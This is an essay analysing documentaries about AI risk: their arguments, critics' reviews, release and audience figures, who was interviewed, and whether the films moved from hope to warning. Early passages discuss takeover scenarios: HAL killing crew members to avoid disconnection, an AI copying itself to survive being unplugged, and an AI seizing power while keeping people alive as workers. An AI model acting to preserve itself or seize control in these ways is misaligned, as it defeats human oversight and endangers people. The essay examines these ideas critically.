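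Grady Booch, a software engineer who also speaks in the film, thinks people would retain control. In his 2016 talk *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, he says that nobody is building machines with that kind of power over the world and that "we can always unplug them". HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, illustrates a fair objection, since it kills most of the crew after learning that the astronauts plan to disconnect it. A machine that could copy itself to other computers could survive being unplugged without killing anyone. People who depended on the machine might also hesitate to unplug it.

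The slow progress in robotics that Brooks expects may protect people better than being able to unplug an AI. Without people, power stations would soon stop, and so would the AI's computers. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to keep people alive until robots could dig coal, repair transformers and make chips. If Brooks is right, that could take decades, and in that time people might notice what the AI was doing and stop it. This protection is temporary and depends on the AI caring about its own future. It also wouldn't prevent an AI from seizing power and keeping people working for it, an outcome closer to Musk's immortal dictator than to extinction.

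### The reviews

Greg Wheeler gave the film 6.5 out of 10 on The Review Geek. He enjoyed the exchanges between scientists who call the danger science-fiction nonsense and others who take it seriously, and he thought the film was balanced overall. But he found Dullea's narration "almost parodical" and felt it sensationalised the subject. The repeated references to *2001* reminded him of an advertisement for Kubrick's film. He noticed that many of the news clips seemed to come from Fox News, though reports from other countries partly made up for it. He wanted more about BabyX and merging with machines.

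Sanzel liked the narration better and heard "a dry menace" in it. He called the film intriguing, occasionally alarmist and a great place to start, and thought it raised far more questions than it tried to answer, probably on purpose. He was less impressed by a quick montage of demagogues, which Pooley uses to suggest who might misuse AI. Catriona Campbell, a human-computer interaction specialist quoted by NZ On Screen, praised the graphics and the score, which she found half menacing and half upbeat. She thought Pooley created real urgency without going "totally doomster".

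Steve Omohundro's website describes the film as even-handed. He appears in it, but he is also among those worried about AI, so the praise suggests that he had little objection to its treatment of the sceptics. The publicity is less balanced than the film. The New Zealand Film Commission promises a discussion "before it's too late". According to Microsoft's listing, the experts disagree about whether the promise of AI outweighs the existential risk, which leaves out those who, like Brooks, think there is little such risk for now.

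### Equal time and divided experts

Weiss-Blatt accuses *The AI Doc* of false balance, which means giving two sides equal attention although the evidence strongly favours one. She says that putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the author of a Harry Potter fan fiction, is not balance. The description is unfair, because Yudkowsky has also written about the dangers of AI for more than 20 years. The charge of false balance would be hard to bring against Pooley. Russell and David Silver of Google DeepMind both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The signatures don't show what share of researchers agree, but they do show that some serious researchers are worried.

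*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, conducted by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the people contacted didn't reply, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. But the researchers who replied clearly don't fall into two camps, one expecting disaster and the other dismissing it.

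Cutting opposed answers together hides that middle group. Someone who thinks AI will probably be wonderful but has a one-in-twenty chance of killing everybody doesn't fit on either side, though that may be the most typical view in the field. In a 2016 study on false balance, Derek Koehler told people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with a statement, and also showed some participants a comment from each side. On questions where the economists mostly agreed, participants who had read the two comments thought the experts were more divided, even though they had also seen the numbers. A caption with survey figures would therefore have helped Pooley's viewers only a little.

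The pairings also make it hard to tell what the experts disagree about. Brooks and Tegmark differ mainly over when very capable machines will arrive, and Cummings doubts that present methods produce competent ones. Etzioni questions whether the machines would have purposes of their own. New evidence could affect one of these disputes without affecting the others. Pooley could have asked every speaker the same questions, such as how likely extinction is this century and which step in the argument they trust least. Their answers would have been easier to compare, though the film would probably have been slower.

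## How the films were released and how many people saw them

Leanne Pooley's film went straight to online shops, which seldom publish their sales, so hardly anyone outside the trade can know how many people watched it. There is more evidence for the other five films, but it uses different measures that can't be added together. The producers of *Transcendent Man* collected chart positions and Netflix ratings, Elon Musk announced a view count for Chris Paine's film, and cinemas reported box-office revenue for Werner Herzog's.

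| Measure | What it counts | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket sold | One admission to a cinema | Anyone who watched at home |
| Cinema or screen booked | One place that showed the film | How many seats were full |
| Advertising impression | One showing of an advertisement to one person | Whether that person noticed it or ever saw the film |
| Video view | One recorded start of an online video | How long it played, and to how many people |
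| User rating | One account's score for the film | Viewers who didn't bother to rate it |
| Chart rank | A film's sales compared with those of other films | How many copies it sold |

Ticket sales are the best of the six measures of audience size, because they count people who paid to attend. But they leave out home viewing, which probably accounts for most of these films' audience. Views and impressions usually overstate the audience, and ratings usually understate it. A chart rank could mislead in either direction, since a documentary that ranked second in a quiet week may have sold very little.

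### Two years without a distributor

According to Felicia Ptolemy, every major distributor sent someone to see *Transcendent Man* around its Tribeca premiere in April 2009, but none bought it. Film companies had just lost a lot of money in the financial crisis. She remembers one typical answer as "love it, but we don't know how to market this." The film went on to festivals in Los Angeles and Amsterdam. *TRANSCENDENT MAN, Film Heralding the Coming Singularity, Launches February 2011*, a press release from the couple's own company, Ptolemaic Productions, reports sold-out screenings there.

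The Ptolemys eventually decided to release their film themselves. It was about technology taking power away from central institutions, and they found it ironic that they were waiting for one to help them. They hired venues for a fixed fee and kept the ticket money. Each evening, Ray Kurzweil gave a talk before the film and answered questions with Barry Ptolemy afterwards.

The tour began on 3 February 2011 at the TIME/Life Building in New York. Ptolemaic Productions announced further evenings at a science museum in San Jose, a cinema in Los Angeles, a historic synagogue in Washington, a cinema in Boston and the Science Museum's IMAX theatre in London, where the tour ended in early April. The company also listed Toronto, without a date. Felicia Ptolemy's later account includes San Francisco but not Toronto, so the plan seems to have changed during the tour.

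The press release lists eight evenings. If each venue held 400 people (an invented figure) and every seat was full, the total audience would have been 3,200. The tour mattered much more as publicity. In the week of the New York screening, *TIME*, which then sold over three million copies a week, ran a cover story on Kurzweil and the singularity that mentioned the film. Kurzweil or Ptolemy also appeared on the programmes of Stephen Colbert, Jimmy Kimmel and Bill Maher. Many more Americans must have encountered Kurzweil's ideas through this coverage than through the film.

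On 1 March, during the tour, the film went on sale on iTunes, on the couple's website and through the video-on-demand services of the three largest American cable companies. In its first week it reached the top 20 of all films on iTunes and second place among documentaries. It stayed second among documentaries, and in the top 30 overall, for 13 weeks.

That is a long run for a film every distributor had turned down, but we can't tell from it how many copies the Ptolemys sold. A later promotion, in which iTunes rented the film for 99 cents for two weeks, gives a better idea. Felicia Ptolemy writes that downloads more than quadrupled, "with thousands of .99 cent sales". If "thousands" meant 8,000, then before the promotion the film had been selling fewer than 2,000 downloads every two weeks. Those sales are too low for a hit, though the film had probably sold faster in March, when the publicity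 was fresh.

The DVD came out on 24 May and reached Amazon's top ten documentaries. The film also went to Netflix, where more than 100,000 accounts rated it in 90 days, about 0.4% of the service's roughly 25 million American subscribers that summer. Felicia Ptolemy considers Netflix by far the film's widest reach, and the ratings are the best evidence that it had a substantial audience. Most people who watch a film never rate it, so the Netflix audience was probably several times larger than the number of ratings, although some members will have rated the film after seeing it elsewhere or without finishing it.

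### The broadcast to 500 cinemas

In August 2011 the Ptolemys staged *Transcendent Man LIVE*, a discussion of the film's ideas at Lincoln Center in New York. Fathom Events, a company owned by the three biggest American cinema chains, transmitted it to more than 500 cinemas in 49 states. Kurzweil and Barry Ptolemy appeared with guests including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the physicist Michio Kaku and the alternative-medicine author Deepak Chopra. Musk and Al Gore, the former US vice-president, made special appearances.

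Felicia Ptolemy says how many cinemas showed the broadcast but not how many tickets were sold. The broadcast would have reached 5,000 people at ten per cinema, or 50,000 at 100 per cinema. Both attendance figures are guesses, and either would fit her description of the event as a success.

Her largest figure is the more than 40 million impressions made by a 30-second trailer for the event, which ran on more than 15,000 cinema screens for four weeks. This is plausible, since North American cinemas sold roughly 100 million tickets in an average four weeks that year, and 15,000 screens were well over a third of those in the United States. The figure is probably a count of everyone who bought a ticket for any film on those screens. It would include people who weren't yet in their seats when the trailer played, and would count someone who went three times that month as three impressions.

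She also reports that DVD sales on Amazon rose 800% on the day of the broadcast. Sales nine times as high could mean 90 copies instead of 10, or 9,000 instead of 1,000.

All these numbers come from the film's producer, who was writing for other filmmakers about a release strategy she was proud of. She had access to the sales reports and no obvious reason to invent anything, but she chose which results to mention, and she gave ranks and percentages where a sales total would have been more useful. Judging by the Netflix ratings, the film probably reached at least 100,000 people and may have reached several times that many.

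### The free weekend

After the premiere of *Do You Trust This Computer?* on 5 April 2018, its producers announced that anyone could stream it free from the film's website, because Musk was paying. BroadwayWorld, which published the announcement, quotes him as saying that it was important for a lot of people to see the film. The announcement doesn't include the amount he paid.

Musk wrote on Twitter on Friday morning that nothing would affect humanity's future more than "digital super-intelligence", and linked to the film. He had 21 million followers at the time, according to Brown's *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie*. News sites reported the tweet within hours, and Ducharme presented it as another of Musk's warnings about AI. This gave the film free publicity of a kind the Ptolemys had toured for months to get.

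Sources differ on when the free stream ended. According to the announcement, it ran for 48 hours, from Thursday midnight to Saturday midnight. In a tweet reproduced in Digital Trends' *Documentary ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ free to stream* (2018), Musk said the film would be free until Sunday night, about a day longer. He may have extended the offer, or just thought of it as lasting the whole weekend. After that, viewers had to rent or buy the film or, in Los Angeles, could see it at the Laemmle Monica cinema, where a paid run had started alongside the free stream.

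Musk said the film had 5 million views in 36 hours. If he was counting from the start of the offer, the 36 hours ended around noon on Saturday, so the final total would have been higher whichever end date is right. He had a reason to want a large number, since he had paid for the stream and speaks in the film, but whoever ran the stream could have told him exactly how many times it had been started.

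Five million views is equal to almost a quarter of his follower count at the time. Usually only a small percentage of followers open any one link, so most of the views probably came from news reports, other people sharing the link, or pages that started the video automatically. If every view had been complete, an average of about 180,000 people would have been watching at any moment for a day and a half. A large video service could handle that many viewers, but it is a large audience for a documentary on a Friday morning.

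The number of people who watched to the end could be much smaller than the number of views. The following calculation illustrates the possible gap, using invented numbers except for the 5 million.

1. Suppose 10% of the 5 million starts were automatic, on pages where nobody meant to watch. That leaves 4.5 million.
2. Suppose each remaining household started the film 1.5 times on average, for instance because someone began on a phone and continued on a television. That makes 3 million households.
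3. Suppose 20% of them reached the end. That makes 600,000.
4. Suppose 1.5 people were in front of each screen. Then 900,000 people saw the whole film.

With these assumptions, fewer than one person saw the whole film for every five views. The result depends mostly on the third step, the share of households that finished the film. If 5% finished, 225,000 people saw the whole film, and if half did, 2.25 million. Free films probably lose more viewers than paid ones, because people who paid nothing have less reason to keep watching. But someone who left after 40 minutes had still heard at least half of Paine's case.

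Even the lowest of these estimates exceeds the cinema audience of any of the other five films with published ticket sales. With Musk's money, Paine probably reached more viewers in a weekend than he would have in a year of ordinary distribution.

### Tickets for Lo and Behold

The release of Herzog's film is the best documented. Magnolia Pictures opened it in 39 American cinemas in August 2016 and later expanded it to a peak of 51. According to The Numbers, it earned $594,912 in the United States and $446,368 elsewhere, for a total of $1,041,280. It earned slightly more on its second weekend than on its first, but only because eight more cinemas were showing it.

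The Numbers' *Domestic Box Office Performance for Magnolia Pictures Movies in 2016* lists 68,776 American tickets. This figure is an estimate. It exactly equals the takings divided by $8.65, the average price of an American cinema ticket that year, and the same calculation reproduces the ticket figure for Magnolia's top film. Art-house cinemas in big cities often charge more than the average, so the actual number may be somewhat lower.

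The Numbers' *Movie Comparison* lists 254 "theatrical engagements" for the film, each of which is one cinema showing it for one week. Ticket sales averaged about 270 per engagement, or fewer than 40 a day.

The European Audiovisual Observatory, which collects admissions from national sources, records 56,249 tickets sold in Europe, including 24,195 in Italy, 13,228 in Britain, 7,209 in Poland and 5,709 in the Netherlands. Its table may be incomplete, because it has no entry for Germany even though the film has a German title and director. The American and European figures add up to about 125,000 tickets. Ticket sales in Argentina, Australia and Russia totalled about $32,000, which would add a few thousand more.

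The Numbers charges for its estimates of home-video sales. The film came out on home video the same day it opened in cinemas, so people who would have bought a ticket could rent it instead. The cinema figures therefore understate interest in the film by more than they would for one that opened only in cinemas.

### Festivals, television and online shops

The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the total European audience for *Plug & Pray* as 53, with 38 in Latvia, 12 in Portugal and 3 in Germany. The figure is useless as a measure of how many people saw the film, because the Observatory's table starts in 2011 and misses the opening weeks in German cinemas. A single full screening at one of the festivals where Jens Schanze won prizes would have had a larger audience.

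Cinephil, the sales agent for *iHuman*, lists 22 festivals for the film, including ones in Toronto and Tallinn. It also quotes a *Variety* report that more than 700 people came to a screening in Amsterdam at ten on a Sunday morning. At the Human documentary festival in Oslo, the film won the prize for best Norwegian documentary, and ROCO Films, which handles the digital rights, also credits it with an audience award. Most of the 22 festivals took place in 2020, when the pandemic forced many of them to cancel screenings or move online, so the Amsterdam audience may have been far from typical.

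The pandemic also disrupted the cinema release of *iHuman*. London's cinemas had to close again six days after the film opened in Britain. Plex, a streaming service, lists box office takings of $80,105 but doesn't specify which countries or dates they cover. If the figure is right and tickets cost $10 on average, the film sold about 8,000 tickets.

Most people who saw Tonje Hessen Schei's film probably watched it on television. Cinephil lists NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, and the German and French partners ZDF and ARTE as involved in the film but gives no audience figures. A single evening broadcast on a national channel can easily draw more people than 22 festivals. ROCO offers a 60-minute version, which would fit a television schedule better than the full film. Online interest seems to have been slight, since Rotten Tomatoes has fewer than 50 user ratings.

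*We Need to Talk About A.I.* had public money from the New Zealand Film Commission and backing from Universal. It came out online while cinemas in much of the world were closed. Rotten Tomatoes dates the streaming release to 15 May 2020, presumably for the United States. Flicks, a New Zealand film guide, lists the film as still available there from the online shops of YouTube, Apple and Amazon. Neither listing gives figures for sales, rentals or viewers.

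The documentary *The AI Doc* took about $1.3 million in cinemas in 2026. If tickets cost $12 on average, it sold about 108,000, somewhat fewer than Herzog's film had ten years earlier, even though it had a well-known distributor and came out when more than a billion people were using AI. Few people pay to see any documentary in a cinema, so the earlier films' small cinema audiences don't prove that the public found AI boring. Moore (2026), in *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release*, reported that the film would be on Netflix in the United States for ten months from 15 September. More people may well watch it there than in cinemas, as happened with *Transcendent Man*.

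### Whether the films changed minds

None of these release figures measures a change of opinion. Felicia Ptolemy thought Google's traffic statistics showed Kurzweil's ideas "entering the zeitgeist", and she noticed that sales jumped after every national press appearance. The jumps show that publicity sold the film, but not that the film persuaded anyone, and many buyers may have agreed with Kurzweil already. People who spend an hour and a half on a documentary about the singularity are not a random sample, and neither are people who follow Musk.

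Researchers have solved this problem for at least one documentary, Al Gore's climate change film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006). The psychologist Jessica Nolan questioned some cinema-goers just before they saw it and others just after. Those who had seen it knew more, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their emissions. However, in a second study she found that willingness right after the film did not necessarily lead to action a month later.

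The economist Grant Jacobsen studied behaviour instead, comparing purchases of voluntary carbon offsets in American postcode areas within ten miles of a cinema that showed Gore's film with purchases in areas further away. In the two months after the release, purchases rose by 50% in the nearer areas relative to the others. He found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later. Together the two studies suggest that a documentary can influence its audience, but that much of the effect fades.

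Someone could repeat Nolan's study with any of the six films by interviewing a few hundred people. Jacobsen's method would be harder to apply to the free weekend of Paine's film, because everyone with an internet connection could watch at the same time, leaving no group farther away to compare them with. Gore's film took about $24 million in American cinemas, roughly 40 times as much as Herzog's, so even an equally persuasive film about AI would have had a much smaller overall effect, which would be harder to detect.

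Opinion polls are too imprecise to detect that effect. The invented estimate is that 900,000 people saw all of Paine's film. Even if all of them were American adults and one in ten changed their mind, that would be 90,000 people out of about 250 million, or fewer than one respondent in a poll of 2,000.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe happened to run a poll of exactly that size in June 2018, two months after the free weekend. In it, 34% of Americans expected machines that could do most human work to be bad for humanity on balance, and 26% expected them to be good. There was no matching poll from March, so we can't tell whether Paine had any influence. The clearest shift in American opinion came much later. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38% in December 2022, and 52% by the summer of 2023. ChatGPT, which had just become famous,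 is a far more likely cause of that shift than the six films, which were all at least three years old by then.

A film could affect policy without a large audience, because one well-placed minister or senator might be enough. Schei's team clearly hoped to reach such people. Cinephil's credits for *iHuman* include an outreach producer and an "impact producer", whose job is to get a film in front of people who can act on it. The impact producer's company, Think-Film Impact, also co-produced the film. The European Union later banned some uses of AI that *iHuman* attacks, but the European Commission had published its AI strategy and appointed expert advisers in 2018, well before the premiere. Similarly, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, four years before Paine's film called for a ban, and in 2017 Musk had asked US state governors to regulate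 AI.

Good evidence of influence would be an official citing one of the films in a debate or a draft law, or later saying it had changed their mind. Without that, a law that came after a film and matches its position shows only that the director and the legislators were worried about the same thing.

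## Who was interviewed, and whether the films moved from hope to warning

Directors who had the same worry about AI had often interviewed the same people. Ten speakers appear in more than one of the six films, and all ten are men.

| Person | Work | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and author | *Transcendent Man*, *Plug & Pray*, *Do You Trust This Computer?* |
| Max Tegmark | Physicist | *Do You Trust This Computer?*, *iHuman*, *We Need to Talk About A.I.* |
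| Michal Kosinski | Psychologist | *Do You Trust This Computer?*, *iHuman*, *We Need to Talk About A.I.* |
| Stuart Russell | AI researcher | *Do You Trust This Computer?*, *iHuman*, *We Need to Talk About A.I.* |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | *Lo and Behold*, *Do You Trust This Computer?* |
| Sebastian Thrun | Roboticist | *Lo and Behold*, *Do You Trust This Computer?* |
| Hiroshi Ishiguro | Roboticist | *Plug & Pray*, *Do You Trust This Computer?* |
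| Neil Gershenfeld | Head of an MIT research centre | *Transcendent Man*, *Plug & Pray* |
| Ben Goertzel | AI researcher | *Transcendent Man*, *iHuman* |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | AI researcher | *iHuman*, *We Need to Talk About A.I.* |

Online cast lists have gaps, so establishing who was interviewed requires checking several. For *Lo and Behold*, the trailer site Video Detective lists Thrun but not Musk, another cast list includes Musk but not Thrun, and Science on Screen lists both.

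Seven of the ten are in Chris Paine's film. Tegmark, Kosinski and Russell are in all of the last three films, so there is a lot of agreement across those films, but some of it comes from the same three men repeating their views.

Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines hardly changes between 2009 and 2018, but the directors present him differently. Barry Ptolemy makes him the hero, Jens Schanze contrasts him with Joseph Weizenbaum, and Paine gives him a few lines in a film with 26 speakers.

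### Who speaks and who is missing

The cast lists name 110 different people, leaving out narrators, passers-by and anyone seen only in archive footage.

| What they do, or why they are in the film | People | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Research or engineering in computing, AI and robotics | 43 | 2 |
| Founding, running or funding companies | 15 | 2 |
| Other academic work, medicine and therapy | 18 | 5 |
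| Writing, broadcasting, film and music | 17 | 1 |
| Government, human rights and campaigning | 7 | 2 |
| Speaking about their own lives or families | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 110 | 20 |

These numbers are approximate. They include only the eight participants whom Filmportal credits for *Plug & Pray*, and the list for *iHuman* omits the Chinese entrepreneurs who sell facial recognition. Many people also fit two rows. Thrun, Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks are in the first row for their research, but all three have also founded companies, so the second row understates how many speakers had a commercial interest.

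Only two of the 43 computing specialists are women, Rumman Chowdhury in *iHuman* and Mary Cummings in *We Need to Talk About A.I.* The field itself explains part of this. Element AI, a Canadian company, found that women were 18% of the authors at leading AI conferences in 2018, but that is still nearly four times their share here. Paine, who wanted more women in AI, has three among the 26 experts on the Do You Trust This Computer? website. Tonje Hessen Schei has six among 21, the highest share in any of the films. (The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz, who uses the pronoun "they", is not among the 20 women.)

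Werner Herzog comes close, with eight women among 29 speakers, but seven appear because of something that happened to them. They include the mother and sisters of Nikki Catsouras, who died in a car crash in 2006. Photographs of her body leaked from the California Highway Patrol, and strangers emailed them to her family. Two others had moved to Green Bank, West Virginia, where a radio telescope keeps wireless signals scarce, because they believed the signals made them ill. Herzog gives these people time that other directors give to professors, though none of them talks about harm from AI.

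All six films feature few people who have experienced AI's effects. The cast lists include no driver who lost a job to a machine and nobody arrested because of a mistaken face match. Enrique Jacome, the surgeon who has forgotten how to operate without a robot, comes closest. Stevie Wonder, in *Transcendent Man*, is the best-known beneficiary, as an early customer for Kurzweil's reading machine for blind people. The gap matters most in *iHuman*, which is largely about present harm, and less on the subject of extinction, because nobody has experienced a superintelligence.

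Full-time AI safety researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, are almost as rare in the films. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist in Leanne Pooley's film, comes closest. Russell had founded a research centre on the subject, and Steve Omohundro had written an influential paper on it, but both also did other work. Filmmakers had few to choose from, probably no more than a hundred or so worldwide when Paine was filming.

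In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They gave the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody has told it that vases matter. Listing everything the robot mustn't break would be impractical, so they suggested penalising it for changing its surroundings more than the job requires. A few minutes on this in a film would have shown viewers that researchers were already working on the problem, and how far they had to go.

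### Three tests

Watched in order of release, documentaries about AI may seem to move from hope to warning in under ten years. In 2009 Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, and by 2018 Musk dreads an immortal dictator. One can test this simple account by comparing the films' main questions, their balance of speakers, and their endings.

The films' questions changed, but the first warning came very early. Ptolemy asks whether people will overcome death, and nine months later Schanze asks whether they should want to. According to Filmportal, Schanze's working title was *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), after Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom and can't make it stop. Schanze and the Ptolemys were filming in some of the same years, so the difference between their films doesn't show that opinion changed in between.

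*Transcendent Man* also covered the dangers. Its Apple TV synopsis mentions critics who think the dangers of the singularity "far outweigh the benefits" and fear that conscious machines might escape human control. Hugo de Garis's prediction of a war over godlike machines would have fitted easily into Paine's film.

Paine shows the change of mood within one film. According to The Film Collaborative's dialogue list, he first asks passers-by whether they love their computers, and one answers, "I think everybody loves their computers." Later he asks whether they trust them, and a woman says that even when hers is off, she still thinks it's on. Schei asks about power, and the British Council's listing for *iHuman* includes the question, "Who punches in what codes for our future?"

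The balance of speakers is harder to judge. At least five of the 18 people in *Transcendent Man* dispute Kurzweil's forecasts or fear the results. Weizenbaum is the only one of the eight speakers in *Plug & Pray* who attacks the whole project, so counting critics would make the most critical early film look the most hopeful. *Do You Trust This Computer?* and *iHuman* lean heavily towards worry, but Pooley later gives the sceptics a large share of her film, so the balance doesn't shift steadily towards warning.

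Expecting slow progress can also count as either pessimism or optimism. Kevin Kelly told Ptolemy that the technology for immortality was much further off than Kurzweil thought, which made him a pessimist. Brooks thinks human-level machines are much further off than Tegmark does, which makes him one of the optimists in Pooley's film. They land on different sides because Ptolemy's audience was supposed to look forward to the technology and Pooley's was not.

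The endings are the best evidence that the films moved from hope to warning. According to MIT Technology Review, *Transcendent Man* closes with consciousness filling the universe and Kurzweil answering "not yet" to the question of whether God exists. Near the end of Paine's film, Kurzweil expresses almost the same idea, that people can come closest to God by merging with AI, but Musk's warning about a dictator and the card about missing regulations follow. The last thing on screen before the credits is a dedication to Stephen Hawking, who had died three weeks before the premiere.

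The endings of *Lo and Behold* and *iHuman* are harder to place in a shift from hope to warning. Near the end of *Lo and Behold*, Herzog asks whether the internet dreams, which is neither a hope nor a warning. *iHuman* ends with a plea for human rights, although Business Doc Europe's *CPH:DOX. iHuman* (2020) reports the impression that humanity would be "major collateral damage".

The films moved somewhat from hope to warning, but most of that change depends on *Transcendent Man*. The other five all start from doubt or worry.

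### Four more documentaries

The Belgian director Frank Theys had covered much of Ptolemy's subject three years earlier in *TechnoCalyps* (2006), a three-part film about people who want to exceed human limits. It includes Kurzweil, de Garis and the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, but also fierce opponents of technology such as Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with letter bombs in a campaign against industrial society. The film is evidence that alarm was part of the genre before Ptolemy's film.

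In *The Singularity* (2012), Doug Wolens arranges his interviews by topic, starting with AI and ending with a part called "Transcend", an order closer to Ptolemy's than to Paine's. Kurzweil speaks first, and Goertzel, David Chalmers and Andy Clark also appear. But Wolens also covers regulation and interviews Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, and Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who opposes remaking human beings. Alex Knapp, who had doubted Kurzweil's record of predictions, still wanted more criticism of the idea that technology grows exponentially.

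Wolens also talked to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views on AI changed much more clearly than the tone of the documentaries did. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner. MIRI's *The AI Doc* (2026) says "we started out as accelerationists" and describes coming to fear the technology after studying it. Yudkowsky was already writing about the danger in the early 2000s, so at least one important group had gone from hope to warning before any of the six films came out.

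Maxim Pozdorovkin's *The Truth About Killer Robots* (2018) is the bleakest of the four. It is about people whom machines have already killed, including a worker crushed by an industrial robot at a Volkswagen factory and a driver whose Tesla was steering itself. It also covers the gunman whom Dallas police killed in 2016 with a bomb carried by a robot. These cases have little to do with superintelligence, and in Dallas an officer controlled the robot, so the decision to kill was entirely human. But unlike most of the other directors, Pozdorovkin starts from actual victims.

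*Machine* (2019) came out a year later and is calmer. Machine's *The Experts* lists 16 speakers, only one of them a woman. They include Nick Bostrom, who worries about superintelligence, and Brooks, who doesn't. Ishiguro appears again, as do Tim Urban and Scott Phoenix from Paine's film. RNZ's *Machine* (2020), a review from New Zealand's public radio, says the film tries to reassure viewers that robots won't hunt them down soon. The reviewer took the film's final message to be that people will have to apply some human intelligence to developing AI.

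With these four added, the trend looks weaker but doesn't disappear. In the films up to 2012, even the opponents usually argue about Kurzweil's kind of future, in which people become more than human. From 2016 on, the directors mostly ask what machines will do to people who stay as they are. The subject changed as much as the mood did, though ten films are too few to measure the shift precisely.

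### What the directors were reacting to

The public warnings began in earnest in 2014. That spring, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote the article from which Schei later took her opening quotation. They started by discussing *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, and complained that few people outside small non-profit institutes were seriously studying the risks.

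Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in July. He argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, because skill at achieving goals doesn't ensure that the goals are good. He also argued that people might get only one chance to give the first superintelligence the right goals if it got far enough ahead to stop all rivals. Musk recommended the book to his followers in August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

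In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded, brought researchers together in Puerto Rico. Their open letter asked for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million to fund that research. A second letter, in July, called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

There is direct evidence that this campaign led to Paine's film. Messenger Mountain News, a local paper in California, spoke to his cinematographer, Thaddeus Wadleigh, and reports that the January letter was the impetus. (The paper also gives the producers' figure of 1.4 million viewings, far below Musk's 5 million.) Paine filmed one of the institute's private dinners, and his main speakers include Russell and Tegmark, who wrote the 2014 article with Hawking.

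In the film, however, Paine combines the two letters. He shows news reports about the July letter against autonomous weapons, then cuts to Tegmark explaining that "this open letter" asks the field to aim for beneficial intelligence, which describes the January letter. Viewers could easily think that thousands of experts had signed one document making both demands.

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 came too late to be the reason. Wadleigh says Paine's film took two and a half years to shoot, so shooting had probably started by the end of 2015. The directors still made good use of Go. Paine shows the victory with an earlier headline predicting that computers might need a hundred years to win at the game, and *Machine* opens with a Chinese master losing to a program. Watching someone lose a game persuades an audience more than a graph does, but neither director seems to have become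 worried because of AlphaGo's victory.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal explains even less. It broke less than three weeks before Paine's premiere, and Messenger Mountain News notes that his footage of the company's chief executive predates it. Pooley's film, which also includes Kosinski, has a copyright date of 2017, the year before the scandal. Schei probably got more material from the scandal, since she uses news coverage of it, but she had started work on *iHuman* years earlier.

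The directors' own interests are the best guide to the danger each film focuses on. Schei had made a film about drones before turning to surveillance and military AI. NetScout, which sells network monitoring, paid for a film about dependence on networks. Musk had appeared in Paine's *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011), and Paine's later film ends with Musk's fears. The Ptolemys admired Kurzweil and made the hopeful film. Schanze had met Weizenbaum in 2005, and his critical film was not prompted by Hawking's warning.

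Directors' interests don't fully explain their films, because some directors changed course while making them. Wadleigh says Paine's team expected it to be easier to show what advanced AI would look like, but found that nobody knew what it would look like or when it would come. In the newspaper's words, the project "turned into a cautionary tale". The campaign of 2014 and 2015 probably made superintelligence an obvious subject for a film, but it doesn't explain Schei's interest in the owners of AI, which fits her earlier work better.

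### Two films from 2026

*The AI Doc* (2026), which Daniel Roher directed with Charlie Tyrell, is frightening in places but ends more hopefully than Paine's film, departing from the trend toward darker films even though AI had become far more capable. Roher was about to become a father, and Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) reports that he asks many of his speakers whether this is a good or a bad time to have a child. One says it is the best time in human history. Another, Tristan Harris, knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school.

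Roher's cast fills one gap in the earlier films, as at least five of the 27 people listed have worked full-time on AI safety, including Yudkowsky and Jan Leike, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also appear, among them Amodei, who wrote about the vase in 2016. Only six of the 27 are women, a share barely above that of the earlier films. The optimists include Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who also appeared in *Transcendent Man*. Ilya Sutskever, who was in *iHuman*, appears again.

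Bui's *Could AI Make This Documentary?* follows Roher from despair to optimism and then to what he calls "apocaloptimism", taking the dangers seriously while hoping for the benefits. He ends with a call to action and says he votes for politicians who deal with the issue. Tyrell's summary is "I believe in the technology, but I don't believe in the tech companies."

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, spoke to Roher for the film and was dismayed by the result. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call it "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". They argue that people who predict AI will end the world and people who predict it will save it both make the mistake of exaggerating what it can do. They also say that Roher's journey is partly an effect of the editing. He presents his third group of speakers as new, but many of the clips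 come from interviews he has already used.

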